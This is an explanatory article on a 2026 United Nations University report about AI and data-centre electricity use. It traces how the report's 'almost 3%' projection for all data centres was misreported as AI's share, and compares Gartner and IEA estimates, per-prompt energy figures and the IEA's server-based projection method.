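# The United Nations University projection that AI could use up to 3% of the world's electricity

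## The United Nations University report and the 3% headline

On 3 June 2026, a research institute of the United Nations University published a report on the environmental impact of the electricity used by artificial intelligence (AI). The report estimated that the world's data centres could use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, almost 3% of the projected world total. Within a week, several news sites had turned this into a claim that AI itself could use 3%, or "up to 3%", of the world's electricity. But data centres also run nearly everything else that people do online, and the report attributed only about 40% of the 2030 figure to AI.

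The United Nations University (UNU) is the academic arm of the UN, and the Institute for Water, Environment and Health (UNU-INWEH) is one of its 13 institutions. The institute was established in 1996, is based in Richmond Hill, Ontario, and receives funding from Canada's foreign ministry. The report has six authors: Miriam Aczel, who led the writing; Sanaz Chamanara; Mir Matin; Aria Farsi; Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector; and Kaveh Madani, the water scientist who directs the institute and led the investigation. The warning about AI that headlines attribute to "the UN" comes from these six people, and member states did not vote on the figure.

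### What the researchers measured

A data centre is a building full of servers and the equipment that cools and powers them. Video streaming, online games, shopping and cloud computing all run in data centres. The yearly electricity use of a country or an industry is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is one billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill. Belgium uses about 82 TWh a year and France about 468. In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues estimate the electricity use of the world's data centres at 448 TWh in 2025, which would rank them eleventh among countries.

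AI uses that electricity in two phases, training and inference. Training builds a model from data and can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 1.3 gigawatt-hours to train (a gigawatt-hour is a thousandth of a terawatt-hour). OpenAI has published no figure for GPT-4, its successor, but outside analysts think it probably took 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A single request uses very little electricity, but at 0.42 watt-hours each, ChatGPT's estimated 2.5 billion prompts a day use 383 gigawatt-hours a year, more than five times the upper estimate for training GPT-4. Aczel and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of all AI energy use to inference. The ChatGPT total is equal to only about 0.04% of the 945 TWh for data centres, but Aczel and colleagues note that the numbers grow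 drastically once the AI in mass platforms such as Google Search is counted.

The researchers set out to measure the footprint of electricity, meaning the carbon emissions, water and land involved in generating it. They started with the quantity of electricity used for one AI image, one training run or a year of the world's data centres, for example, and multiplied it by the carbon, water or land attributed to each kilowatt-hour. They used global averages for world totals. For the 20 countries and territories with the most data centres, they calculated separate values from each one's mix of coal, gas, nuclear, hydropower and other sources, because the same server has a different footprint in Poland than in Sweden.

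The report measures carbon, water and land footprints together because they can move in opposite directions. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 72% on average, according to the report, but increases the water footprint more than thirtyfold and the land footprint a hundredfold. A company that reports only carbon could therefore look greener while using more of a dry region's water. This is the report's main argument, and it does not rely on the 3% figure.

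The 945 TWh figure in all these calculations comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and projections. The researchers did not model it themselves. The IEA published it in April 2025, when Scientific American covered it in *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*, so the number that made the headlines in June 2026 was more than a year old. The researchers also took many of their other inputs from outside sources, including the training energy of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and the number of prompts that ChatGPT receives, and calculated the footprints from these.

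"This report is not a case against artificial intelligence," Madani said in the press release, which UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, published as *UN Scientists* (2026). Madani also called for responsible use, and for communities that host data centres or mine the minerals for them to share in the benefits. The report recommends that governments require companies to disclose footprints in standard units, and that they plan for data centres as they plan for other large users of power and water. It also recommends that developers choose lighter default settings and that users pick the smallest model that does the job. The report credits AI with helping to forecast electricity demand, manage water and improve climate models.

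The university's web page for the report was first titled *The Environmental Cost of Artificial Intelligence*, a title the Japan Science and Technology Agency was still using in August 2026. The report's cover had the narrower title "AI's Energy Use" from the start, and the page now matches it. The page now links to a PDF filed under October 2026, but it still gives 3 June as the publication date and has no correction note. It is unclear whether any figures changed between that PDF and the June version, which the press used.

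### From "data centres" to "AI"

Aczel and colleagues write that, if current trends hold, data centres' electricity consumption could exceed 945 TWh in 2030, "accounting for almost 3% of projected global electricity use". This figure covers all data centres, not just AI, and is a share of the electricity the world is expected to use in 2030, which is more than it uses today. They estimate more tentatively that AI would use 378 TWh if its share of data-centre electricity rises to 40%, "as some projections suggest".

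The press release of 3 June opens with a different phrase, "the global data centres powering artificial intelligence". This could mean all data centres, which is what the number covers, or only those that serve AI. The rest of the release doesn't clarify which, because it omits AI's 40% share. Its subheading attributes the electricity use to AI itself: "its power use triples that of 650 million". The phrase "almost three per cent" appears in a list of figures near the end, where it still refers to data centres. So the UN's own publicity was the first to attribute the data centres' electricity use to AI, before any journalist reported the story.

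The institute put out a second release the same day, which The Maritime Executive ran as *UN Details Escalating Water, Land, and CO2 Emission Consequences* (2026). It includes AI's share, but an editing error makes it misleading. One sentence says AI could consume 374 TWh in 2030 (the report has 378), and the next begins, "On current trajectories that figure could roughly double to 945 TWh by 2030". As written, "that figure" is AI's consumption, and a reader in a hurry would not notice the mistake. The writer must have meant a different figure, since twice 374 is only 748. Twice 448, the data-centre total for 2025, is 896, which is reasonably close to 945.

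Amanda Turnbull-McRae, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, wrote about the report on 4 June for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. *UN report warns AI could soon use 3% of world's electricity* (2026) gave the estimate as "AI's energy use could double to consume 3% of the world's electricity", omitting data centres and the word "almost". The word "double" suggests where the error came from, because in the UNU report only the total for all data centres doubles. AI's own consumption roughly quadruples, from 93 TWh in 2025 to 378 TWh in 2030. The article also compares the emissions with those of the United Kingdom and the water with what the whole world drinks. Both comparisons are in the second release but not the first, so Turnbull-McRae probably worked from the second, which contains the misplaced "that figure".

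The Science Media Centre in New Zealand, which gathers scientists' comments for journalists, also introduced its page *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030* with the 3% for AI and the same two comparisons. Milton, at its Australian counterpart, wrote in *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns* that AI could use enough electricity to power all of Sub-Saharan Africa for more than five years. That figure is again based on the data-centre total. By the calculation of Aczel and colleagues, which counts only household use, AI's share would last about 2.2 years.

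On 7 June the American site Live Science republished Turnbull-McRae's article under a new headline, *AI could consume up to 3% of world's electricity the UN warns*. The text beneath still has a plain 3%. "Up to 3%" makes the figure a maximum, although the UNU report had said that consumption "could exceed" it. An editor may have meant the phrase as a cautious version of "almost 3%", which is a single estimate just below 3%. Live Science labels the piece as opinion and credits The Conversation, but someone who sees only the headline would take a law lecturer's summary for a statement by the UN.

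Other outlets handled the same material more accurately. The Australian investors' site Switzer ran the identical article a day later as Turnbull-McRae's *UN warns datacentres may soon chew through 3% of global electricity* (2026). This headline correctly attributes the 3% to data centres, but the text still attributes it to AI. The Associated Press (AP) had the story right from the beginning. In a report printed by the Jamaica Gleaner as *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres rival most countries* (2026), the AP wrote that data centres "will account for nearly 3 per cent" of projected world use, and separately gave AI's share of data-centre energy as 20% now and 40% by 2030. Its only error was printing 935 instead of 945. Two weeks later, Chua's *AI data centres' electricity use nears country-scale levels, finds report* (2026), in the magazine Physics World, also attributed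 the projected use to data centres.

### What outside experts made of the report

Seven academics, including Turnbull-McRae, commented for the Science Media Centre. None of them discussed the 3% figure or pointed out that the page's own introduction had applied it to the wrong thing. Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, came closest when he tried to put the AI-only figure of 374 TWh in context. He was unimpressed by ChatGPT's 383 gigawatt-hours a year, which is less than a tenth of what either of two large New Zealand power stations, Huntly and Manapouri, produces, but he called 374 TWh "more serious territory". He estimated that supplying it would take about 45,000 megawatts of new generating capacity, or some 15% of the solar capacity that China installed last year. The solar comparison understates the capacity needed. Spread evenly over a year, 374 TWh is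 a constant draw of about 43,000 megawatts, so 45,000 megawatts of capacity would suffice only if the plants ran almost without a break, which solar panels can't do because they produce nothing at night.

Alistair Knott, of Victoria University of Wellington, agreed with the report's call for transparency but thought it had missed what drives the growth. He argued that AI companies have taken in vast investments and can repay them only by expanding the market for their products ever faster. Albert Bifet, who directs the AI Institute at the University of Waikato, objected that the report leaves out agentic AI, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. He thought agents could multiply the computing done in data centres, or reduce it if the work moved to people's own devices. Both criticisms concern how much AI people will use, which is the hardest part of any projection for 2030. The UNU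 report took its projections of that use from others.

The remaining comments were mostly about location. Helen Rutter, a hydrogeologist at Lincoln Agritech, accepted the comparisons with households in Sub-Saharan Africa as a guide to scale, but said they do not show how a particular data centre affects a particular aquifer. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at Waikato, stressed that the burden falls on communities least likely to benefit. New Zealand has about 60 data centres, only three of them hyperscale (very large), and Keegan was worried about the larger ones now planned. Nirmal Nair, an electrical engineer at Auckland, however, took New Zealand's absence from the report to mean that many of the risks may not yet apply there, and said the country should go ahead and build. Nair disclosed that he advises an AI start-up in the power sector.

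The AP found a similar spread of opinion in the United States. Caleb Max, president of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, said AI's benefits are "more than worth" the energy. Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell University who was not involved in the report, saw more value in a UN body considering carbon, water, land and environmental justice together than in any single number. He said the public should be "concerned, but not panicked". He also criticised the industry's secrecy, as did Aczel and Madani, who told the AP that many companies do not disclose how much electricity their data centres use, or even where they are. Because of this secrecy, even the report's figure of 448 TWh for 2025 is an estimate, although the year had ended before the report came out.

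## The electricity used by AI and by all data centres

AI's share of the 448 TWh is even harder to estimate than the total, because electricity meters measure the use of a whole building, not of each program running in it. The 93 TWh that Aczel and colleagues give for 2025 is 21% of the total, but about a third of 1% of the world's electricity. Their figure for 2030, 378 TWh, is simply 40% of the 945 TWh for all data centres, and just under 1.2% of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use that year.

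A headline about AI should have used these smaller figures, though they are less reliable. The 93 TWh comes from Gartner, a company that sells technology research to businesses. Aczel and colleagues cite the IEA's 2025 report for the 40%. Gartner and the IEA differ on what counts as AI, and AI's share of world electricity in 2030 ranges from 0.9% to 1.5% depending on the definition.

### Where to draw the line around AI

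Gartner (2025) published the 93 TWh figure in a November press release, as an estimate for "AI-optimized servers". The release doesn't define the term, but presumably it means servers with graphics processors or similar chips. Gartner expected them to use 432 TWh in 2030, or 44% of all data-centre electricity. Aczel and colleagues described the 2025 figure as the electricity used by "AI workloads", which is slightly different because some AI workloads run on ordinary servers. For 2030 they based their AI figure on the IEA instead, and got 378 TWh rather than Gartner's 432 TWh.

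The 93 TWh also leaves out cooling, as is clear from a newer table that Gartner (2026) released a week after the UNU report. It divides the 447 TWh of 2025 into 95 for AI-optimised servers, 193 for conventional servers and 159 for "cooling and other infrastructure". AI chips give off a lot of heat, and removing it takes more electricity. Splitting the 159 TWh in proportion to the servers' own use raises AI's total to about 147 TWh, a third of all data-centre electricity. That is probably too high, because many AI servers are in new, efficient buildings. Spencer and Singh (2026) estimate in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's update to its 2025 report, that the data centres of the largest technology companies used only 13% more electricity in 2025 than their computing equipment alone, while companies' own server rooms used 89% more. Adding 13% to the 95 TWh for AI-optimised servers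 would bring AI's total to about 107 TWh.

The missing cooling affects other results in the UNU report. Aczel and colleagues calculated AI's carbon emissions for 2025, about 40 million tonnes, from the 93 TWh, which leaves out cooling. By the same reasoning, the emissions should be 13 to 55% higher. The apparent quadrupling of AI's electricity use by 2030 may also be partly an artefact, because the 378 TWh for 2030 is a share of all the electricity data centres use, including cooling. If AI used 147 TWh in 2025, its use would grow only about two and a half times.

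The IEA classes servers as accelerated if they contain graphics processors or similar hardware, and as conventional if they have only ordinary central processors. Some accelerated servers do heavy computing other than AI, such as scientific simulation. According to Scientific American, the IEA attributed 15% of data centres' electricity in 2024 to AI servers, which is about 62 TWh. Gartner's growth rates imply 52 TWh for the same year. The IEA's figure also seems to leave out cooling, because AI servers took 24% of the electricity used by servers, servers take about 60% of a data centre's electricity, and 24% of 60% is roughly 15%. Alex de Vries, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who was not involved in the IEA's work, thought the estimate was too low and called the report "a bit vague when it comes to AI specifically".

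*Energy demand from AI*, the chapter of the IEA's 2025 report that contains the projection of 945 TWh for all data centres, projects that the electricity use of accelerated servers will grow by 30% a year. At that rate, it would rise from 62 TWh to about 300 TWh in six years, or 32% of the 945 TWh. Spencer and Singh expect cooling and other overheads to add an average of 29% in 2030, which would bring the 300 TWh to 387 TWh, or 41%. The UNU report's 40% is therefore a reasonable reading of the IEA's projection if it includes cooling and other overheads.

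The IEA's 2026 update uses a wider category, the AI-focused data centre, meaning one with large numbers of accelerated servers. The name suggests that the IEA counts whole sites, including cooling, storage and ordinary servers, but the accompanying chart is labelled "server type", so the category may be narrower. The IEA estimates that electricity use in these data centres grew by 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres. Spencer and Singh expect electricity use in AI-focused data centres to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. That implies at most 155 TWh in 2025, or about a third of the 485 TWh that the IEA now gives for all data centres that year. AI-focused data centres would therefore account for about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and 1.5% in 2030.

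The table compares these measures. The figures for accelerated servers are calculated from the IEA's growth rate, and all the shares are calculated using its projection of world electricity use.

| Boundary | Source | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Share of world electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | Aczel and colleagues | 448 | 945 | just under 3% |
| "AI workloads" | Aczel and colleagues | 93 | 378 | 1.2% |
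| AI-optimised servers, without cooling | Gartner, November 2025 | 93 | 432 | 1.3 to 1.4% |
| Accelerated servers, without cooling | IEA, 2025 | about 80 | about 300 | 0.9% |
| AI-focused data centres | Spencer and Singh | at most 155 | 465 | 1.5% |

The IEA's total for 2030 barely changed between its two reports, so much of the gap between 300 and 465 TWh probably comes from what it counts as AI.

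All of these projections may already be out of date. In its June 2026 table, Gartner expects AI-optimised servers to use 175 TWh in 2026 (31% of all data-centre electricity) and 258 TWh in 2027 (37%). At that pace, AI's share would reach the UNU report's 40% well before 2030, even without counting the electricity used to cool the servers.

### Cases near the boundary

Counting by hardware is practical because companies that track the industry know roughly how many chips of each kind manufacturers ship. But it gives odd results for some of the most common uses of AI.

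Recommendation engines, the software that picks the next video or post in a feed, are AI by any technical definition and were widely used long before ChatGPT. Spencer and Singh list them among the services into which AI is spreading. Their electricity use is counted as conventional computing if they run on ordinary processors and as AI if they run on graphics processors. Some of the growth in AI's electricity use may therefore come from companies moving older services to graphics processors.

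Web search is harder to classify, because one request can involve both AI and conventional computing. Aczel and colleagues assume that a conventional search uses 0.3 watt-hours, a figure Google published in 2009, and that a search with an AI-written answer uses 3 watt-hours. One could attribute all 3 watt-hours to AI, or only the extra 2.7 on the grounds that the user would have searched anyway. The number of users is also uncertain. According to the UNU report, Google engages over a billion people a day in AI-assisted interactions, but the news item it cites gives 1.5 billion users a month for the AI summaries.

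AI also needs ordinary processors to store data, serve web pages and run the tools that an AI agent uses to look something up or execute a program. A count of accelerated servers excludes these processors unless they are in the same servers. Counting whole AI sites instead would include them, along with any work in the building unrelated to AI.

Servers also use electricity while they wait for work. In the IEA's model, a server draws a fixed amount of idle power at all times, and more as it gets busier. Suppose a server draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full load. At half load it draws 6 kilowatts, a third of which is idle power. It seems fair to attribute this idle power to AI if the company bought the server for AI, and estimates based on hardware counts do so. An estimate built up from individual prompts can easily miss it.

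None of these figures include AI that runs on a phone, in a car or in a factory robot, because it doesn't use a data centre. Spencer and Singh think that AI on such devices could use a substantial amount of electricity in total because there would be so many of them, but they consider the amount uncertain. For now, a company that moves a task from its servers to its customers' phones lowers AI's recorded electricity use, whether or not it saves any electricity. The figures also leave out the mobile and broadband networks that carry requests to data centres; the IEA excludes these networks from its model.

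### How much of the growth is due to AI

One defence of the headline is that AI is the only reason data centres are growing. Gartner's latest table partly supports this. It shows data centres' electricity use growing by 118 TWh in 2026, with AI-optimised servers accounting for 80 TWh of the increase, cooling and other infrastructure for 36 TWh, and conventional servers for only 2 TWh. If the extra cooling is mostly for the AI servers, then almost all of the growth is due to AI. Grid operators focus on growth because they have already connected the older data centres and now have to find power for the new ones.

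But this argument cannot justify the 3% figure. Even if AI accounted for all the growth in data centres' electricity use between 2025 and 2030, adding 497 TWh to the 93 TWh it used in 2025, it would use 590 TWh in 2030, or about 1.8% of the world's electricity. The other 355 TWh of data centres' use in 2030 was already going to other services and some of the cooling in 2025.

The growth in data centres' electricity use also shouldn't all be attributed to AI. In the IEA's 2025 projection, accelerated servers make up almost half of the increase to 2030 and conventional servers about 20%, with the rest going to cooling, storage and networks. If only the growth from servers is counted, AI is responsible for about 70%. In the 2026 update, AI-focused data centres add at least 310 TWh by 2030, about two-thirds of the increase, while the electricity use of all other data centres still grows by nearly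 half. Data centres were also expanding before the AI boom. Their electricity use grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024, and ChatGPT was released only in late 2022.

Demand for other computing may still be growing, even though Gartner's figures for conventional servers are nearly flat. AI chips need a special kind of memory that takes three times as much factory capacity to make as ordinary memory, and Spencer and Singh report that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. If AI is making ordinary servers scarcer and more expensive, other services would have grown faster without it, and less of the net growth is due to AI than it appears from the table.

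The IEA's figures for 2025 fall between these positions. AI-focused data centres added about 50 TWh, out of roughly 70 TWh for the whole sector, so they accounted for most of the growth but not all of it.

### Adding up the prompts

Another way to estimate AI's electricity use is to count the requests people make and multiply by the energy each one uses. At 0.42 watt-hours each, prompts to ChatGPT, the best-known AI product, use 383 gigawatt-hours a year, only 0.4% of the 93 TWh total.

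The energy per prompt is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. OpenAI puts an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours and Google puts a median Gemini text prompt at 0.24, both lower than the figure Aczel and colleagues used. Very long answers from the largest models can take more than 10 watt-hours, but even if every ChatGPT prompt took 10, the total would be about 9 TWh, a tenth of what the report attributes to AI. The number of prompts dates from mid-2025 and has probably grown since, but at 0.42 watt-hours each, it would have to grow more than two hundredfold to reach the report's figure.

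Aczel and colleagues made similar calculations for other uses. For images, they assume that people generate 300 million a day, almost nine times an estimate for 2023, at 2.9 watt-hours each. This comes to 318 gigawatt-hours a year. For video, they assume a near future with 25 million clips a day. The total would be 821 gigawatt-hours a year if every clip took 90 watt-hours, and 1.4 TWh if a fifth were more complex and took 415 watt-hours each. Text, images and the more demanding video scenario together use about 2.1 TWh, or about 2% of the 93 TWh.

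Aczel and colleagues' largest figure is for search. If all of the world's 5 trillion yearly web searches used 3 watt-hours each, they would take 15 TWh. This brings the sum to 17 TWh, still less than a fifth of the 93 TWh. But 3 watt-hours is a high estimate by the report's own evidence, which includes recent analyses that put standard language-model queries at 0.05 to 0.3 watt-hours. At 0.3 watt-hours, AI search would use no more than they assume for conventional search, and the sum would be less than 4 TWh.

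Spencer and Singh calculated how much electricity AI would use if it answered 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches. Allowing a generous 1 watt-hour per query, they got about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. They concluded that most of the capacity AI companies are planning must be for something other than answering text questions. The companies that publish energy figures per prompt have not explained how they will divide that capacity among different uses.

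Several things could explain the gap. Some of it is chatbots other than ChatGPT, and image generators run outside the big platforms, which usage statistics mostly miss. Much more could be AI that people don't think of as prompting, such as feed ranking, customer support and automated document processing inside companies. The 93 TWh also includes electricity used by idle servers and by non-AI work on accelerated servers, which accounts for part of the difference.

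Agents could matter even more in the coming years. They plan a task, use other programs and check their own results, often unattended, and every step takes computation. Spencer and Singh roughly estimate that when an agent reasons at length, the graphics processors alone use about 50 watt-hours per task, more than a hundred times the electricity of an average ChatGPT query. A billion such tasks a day would use about 18 TWh a year. Agents were less common in 2025 than they are now, so they probably account for more of the projected growth than of the 93 TWh.

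### The split between training and inference

Training is the other obvious candidate, but if 80 to 90% of the 93 TWh goes to inference, as in the UNU report, only 9 to 19 TWh is left for training. That would still be enough for 150 to 310 runs the size of GPT-4's, at 60 gigawatt-hours each. Companies release far fewer frontier models than that in a year, but they also run experiments, abandon some models and train others several times with different settings. The 74 to 84 TWh for inference is harder to account for, because the uses counted in the report total 17 TWh at most. Either most inference is out of public view, or training uses more electricity than the report's figures imply.

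The evidence for the 80 to 90% figure for inference is thin. Aczel and colleagues cite a preprint by Jegham and colleagues, *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), which according to its subtitle is a benchmark of inference in language models. Such a benchmark measures the energy used by requests, so the split between training and inference for the whole industry probably comes from somewhere else. The UNU report's own figures can produce a similar number. GPT-4 took about 60 gigawatt-hours to train and ChatGPT uses 383 a year, which makes inference 86% of the two combined. But this compares one successful training run with a year's use of a service that has run on several models, and it leaves out the electricity used for experiments.

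Spencer and Singh also write that the balance "has already shifted decisively from training to inference", but they give no percentage. However, they name large-scale training first among the workloads that might explain the companies' planned capacity. It is reasonable to believe that inference now uses more electricity than training, but only the companies could settle whether its share is 60% or 90%, by publishing how they use their chips.

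Picking smaller models and asking for shorter answers, as the UNU report recommends, saves electricity only in inference, so the amount users can save depends on how much electricity inference uses. Aczel and colleagues calculate that a "concise mode" in ChatGPT, with answers about 30% shorter, would save 87 to 98 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 0.1% of the 93 TWh.

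## How the 2030 figure of 945 terawatt-hours was projected

The IEA started from forecasts of how many servers companies would buy, worked out how many would be running in 2030, and multiplied that number by the electricity each would use. The result, 945 TWh, is its base case, or central projection. Aczel and colleagues compared it with a figure for 2025 that appears to come from Gartner.

### Tracing the numbers

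Aczel and colleagues cite the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) for the "almost 3%" (number 56 in their reference list). *Energy and AI* projects that data centres will use "around 945 TWh by 2030", or "just under 3%" of the world's electricity consumption. Aczel and colleagues kept the figure but changed "around" to "could exceed", a slightly stronger claim, although the IEA's data tables do give 946.

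The UNU report also introduces the projection with the words "if current trends hold", but the IEA projected somewhat faster growth than that. Data centres' electricity use had been growing by 12% a year, and six more years at that rate would have brought it to about 820 TWh. The IEA's figure is higher because it used market forecasts that predicted companies would buy more servers, and more powerful ones.

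The earlier figures are harder to trace. For the 415 TWh that data centres used in 2024, Aczel and colleagues cite reference 57, a set of UN population statistics. They probably meant reference 56, from the IEA, which gives the same 415 TWh and the same 1.5% share of world electricity. They cite no source for their 2025 figure of 448 TWh. The next sentence cites reference 57 again, but appropriately, because it compares data centres with the population of Sub-Saharan Africa.

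The 448 TWh figure for 2025 almost certainly comes from Gartner. Gartner's November 2025 press release gives exactly this figure, and Aczel and colleagues cite the same release (reference 61) for the 93 TWh used by AI. The IEA's 2025 report can't be the source, because its tables go straight from 2024 to 2030. A year later, the IEA put the 2025 figure at 485 TWh.

The UNU report's figure of 378 TWh for AI in 2030 also appears in the IEA's tables, but only as the figure for hyperscale data centres, such as those of Amazon and Google. This is probably a coincidence, since 378 is also 40% of 945. If it isn't, the UNU report's figure is for the electricity used by hyperscale data centres, not by AI.

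### From servers sold to electricity used

The IEA's method comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre that has developed it over two decades. The modellers count the machines in data centres and estimate how much electricity each kind uses, so they don't need to know how many people use AI, or what for.

The projection starts with server shipment figures for 2019 to 2028, which the market research company IDC supplies to the IEA. The figures for the later years are forecasts, and the IEA assumes that the trend continues through 2029 and 2030.

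The IEA then converts shipments into a stock, the number of servers in use at one time. It expects the stock to grow by more than 60% by 2030, with about a third of the increase coming from companies keeping their servers longer. If servers last five years, those running in 2030 will all have been sold from 2026 onwards, after the IEA published its projection in April 2025. If sales also keep rising, at least two-fifths of those servers would date from 2029 and 2030, which IDC's forecast doesn't cover. That share would be smaller if servers lasted longer.

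The modellers then need the power of each server. An accelerated server with two AI chips is rated below 2 kilowatts, while one with eight can exceed 10. In the base case, accelerated servers remain less than a tenth of all servers, but their total capacity grows almost fivefold by 2030, while that of conventional servers grows 1.8 times.

Average server utilisation, the share of computing capacity in use, is below 20% in the smaller, less efficient server rooms that companies run for themselves and up to 50% in hyperscale data centres. An idle modern server still draws around 35% of its rated power, down from about 60% in 2010.

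For one class of server in one type of data centre, the calculation amounts to:

E = N × [I + u × (M − I)] × h × PUE

- E is the electricity used in a year.
- N is the number of servers in use.
- M is the most power a server draws in operation, which can be well below its rated power, especially for AI servers.
- I is its idle power.
- u is its utilisation, from 0 to 1.
- h is the number of hours in a year, 8,760.
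- PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the electricity used by the whole data centre divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling, power supply and lighting add half as much again.

The part in square brackets is a server's average power.

If companies bought 200,000 AI servers a year and kept each for five years, one million would be in use. If each server drew 10 kilowatts at most and 3.5 when idle, and had a utilisation of 50%, its average power would be 3.5 + 0.5 × (10 − 3.5), or 6.75 kilowatts. Each would use 59,130 kilowatt-hours a year, and all one million would use about 59 TWh. In hyperscale data centres, which had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2024, the total would be 67 TWh.

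Small changes to these inputs have large effects on the total. If companies kept the servers for six years instead of five, the total would rise to 81 TWh without any increase in sales. It would also be 81 TWh if the original million servers were in companies' own server rooms, with a utilisation of 20% and a PUE of 1.92, though they would do only two-fifths as much work.

The IEA makes this calculation for three types of data centre: hyperscale sites, companies' own server rooms, and shared facilities that rent out space or computing. It adds the electricity used by storage drives and by the network equipment inside the building before multiplying by PUE. The total excludes cryptocurrency mining, which used around 125 TWh in 2023.

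Readers can check the global figure using the IEA's published tables. In the 2030 projection, computing equipment has a capacity of 174 gigawatts and draws 48% of that on average, and the average PUE is 1.29. Multiplying these by the hours in a year gives about 944 TWh, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. In 2024 the capacity was 68 gigawatts, the average draw 49% and the PUE 1.41. Average draw and PUE both fall by 2030, so all of the growth comes from added capacity. Since capacity grows 2.6 times while the number of servers grows only about 1.6 times, the average server's power capacity must also grow about 1.6 times.

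The IEA divides the equipment among regions using IDC's breakdown, which it refines with data-centre revenues and a World Bank index of how widely each country had adopted digital technology in 2016. Electricity use in the United States is projected to rise from 183 TWh in 2024 to 426 TWh in 2030, in China from 102 to 277, and in Europe from 68 to 113. Mistakes in this step would distort the regional figures but hardly change the world total, because only the PUE differs much between regions here. For example, moving 50 TWh of computing from the United States to China would add about 6 TWh to the total.

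### Which inputs are measured

Very little of this is measured. The table shows where the IEA gets its main inputs.

| Input | Source | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Server shipments to 2028 | IDC, compared with data from other analysts and researchers | Bought |
| Server shipments in 2029 and 2030 | Continuation of the earlier trend | Judged |
| Server lifetime, power and utilisation | Estimates for the United States | Estimated, then applied worldwide |
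| Idle power of conventional servers | Database of standard efficiency tests | Measured |
| Idle power of accelerated servers | Research literature | Estimated |
| Storage drives | Published shipments of hard disks, with US estimates for other drives | Partly estimated |
| Network equipment | Number of ports on the servers, all assumed to be in constant use | Judged |
| PUE | Research on climate and building type, with a trend informed by Google's own reports | Modelled, with some company measurements |

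Even the 415 TWh figure for 2024 comes from the model, because few governments require data centres to report their electricity use. The IEA states that all historical figures for the world "are modelled estimates, not measured data". The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), from two months before the report, gives a range of 0.9% to 1.3% for data centres' share of the world's electricity in 2022. The top of that range is over 40% higher than the bottom.

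The most important input, the capacity figure of 174 gigawatts, is also the hardest for outsiders to check. The IEA's tables include capacity, average load, PUE and electricity use, but not the underlying shipment data, which comes from IDC, a commercial provider. Readers without access to that data can repeat the multiplication above but can't test whether the capacity figure is sensible.

It is also unclear how much else depends on IDC. According to the February slides, the IEA relied on IDC for data on both the number of servers and how they run. But in the annex to the April report, the data on how they run come mainly from American estimates. The IEA may have changed its source or combined the two.

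Using American estimates for the whole world is reasonable when nothing better exists, but the United States accounted for only 44% of data centres' electricity use in 2024. If servers elsewhere are older or less busy, the estimate for the other 56% could be wrong in either direction. If equipment drew an average of 53% of its capacity in 2030 instead of 48%, the total would be almost 100 TWh higher.

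### Assumptions about chips, grids and efficiency

The IEA relies on shipment forecasts instead of modelling chip factories. These forecasts already reflect supply limits as well as demand, so the base case includes whatever shortages the forecasters expected in 2024. They could not have known about the later shortage of memory for AI chips. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of the IEA's 2026 update, this shortage will probably last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA still left its central projection almost unchanged, at 950 TWh.

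The base case is more optimistic about grid connections. A new data centre can wait up to seven years for a connection in northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, and up to ten in the Netherlands. The IEA estimates that grid problems could delay around 20% of the capacity planned by 2030, but it seems to have left this capacity in the base case. If a fifth of the growth from 2024 did not happen by 2030, the total would be about 106 TWh lower, or roughly 840 TWh. This figure is probably too low, because a delayed data centre could still open before 2030, and a company could install its servers somewhere else.

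The IEA also assumes that data centres will become more efficient. Average PUE falls from 1.41 to 1.29, mostly through better cooling, which saves around 90 TWh in 2030. Conventional servers use less power when idle, and the hardware in both conventional and accelerated servers improves. The IEA expects smaller savings from changes in how accelerated servers are run, because they are already busy much of the time and use little power idling.

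The formula does not account separately for more efficient AI software, because its inputs do not include the number of prompts or the energy per prompt. If a company halves the computing needed to answer each question, the projection falls only if the company buys fewer servers or uses them less. It might instead use the spare capacity to answer more questions. The forecasts of server sales therefore already include a guess about how much growing use will offset the savings.

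### Combining Gartner's 2025 with the IEA's 2030

The UNU report takes its 2025 figure from Gartner and its 2030 figure from the IEA, so it compares two separate series. Growth from 448 TWh in 2025 to 945 TWh in 2030 is about 16% a year, while the IEA's own projection, from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, implies about 15%. The difference doesn't affect the headline figures, because the 2025 figure isn't used to calculate the 945 TWh or the 3%.

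The claim that demand will roughly double also holds with the IEA's later figure of 485 TWh for 2025. Data centres' electricity use would then rise by 95% by 2030, compared with 111% in the UNU report. If the report had used Gartner's November release throughout, it would have given 980 TWh in 2030 and growth of about 17% a year.

The combination is more misleading about the recent past. The UNU report gives 415 TWh for 2024 and 448 for 2025 in consecutive sentences, which makes it look as though electricity use grew by only 8% in 2025 and growth would then have to speed up sharply. Growth looks this slow only because the two figures come from different series. Gartner estimated growth of 16% in 2025, which implies about 386 TWh in 2024, and the IEA estimated 17%.

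A baseline of 485 TWh would also make the UNU report's carbon, water and land footprints for 2025 about 8% larger. Carbon emissions would be about 205 million tonnes instead of 189 million, and data centres would overtake France in the ranking of countries by electricity use.

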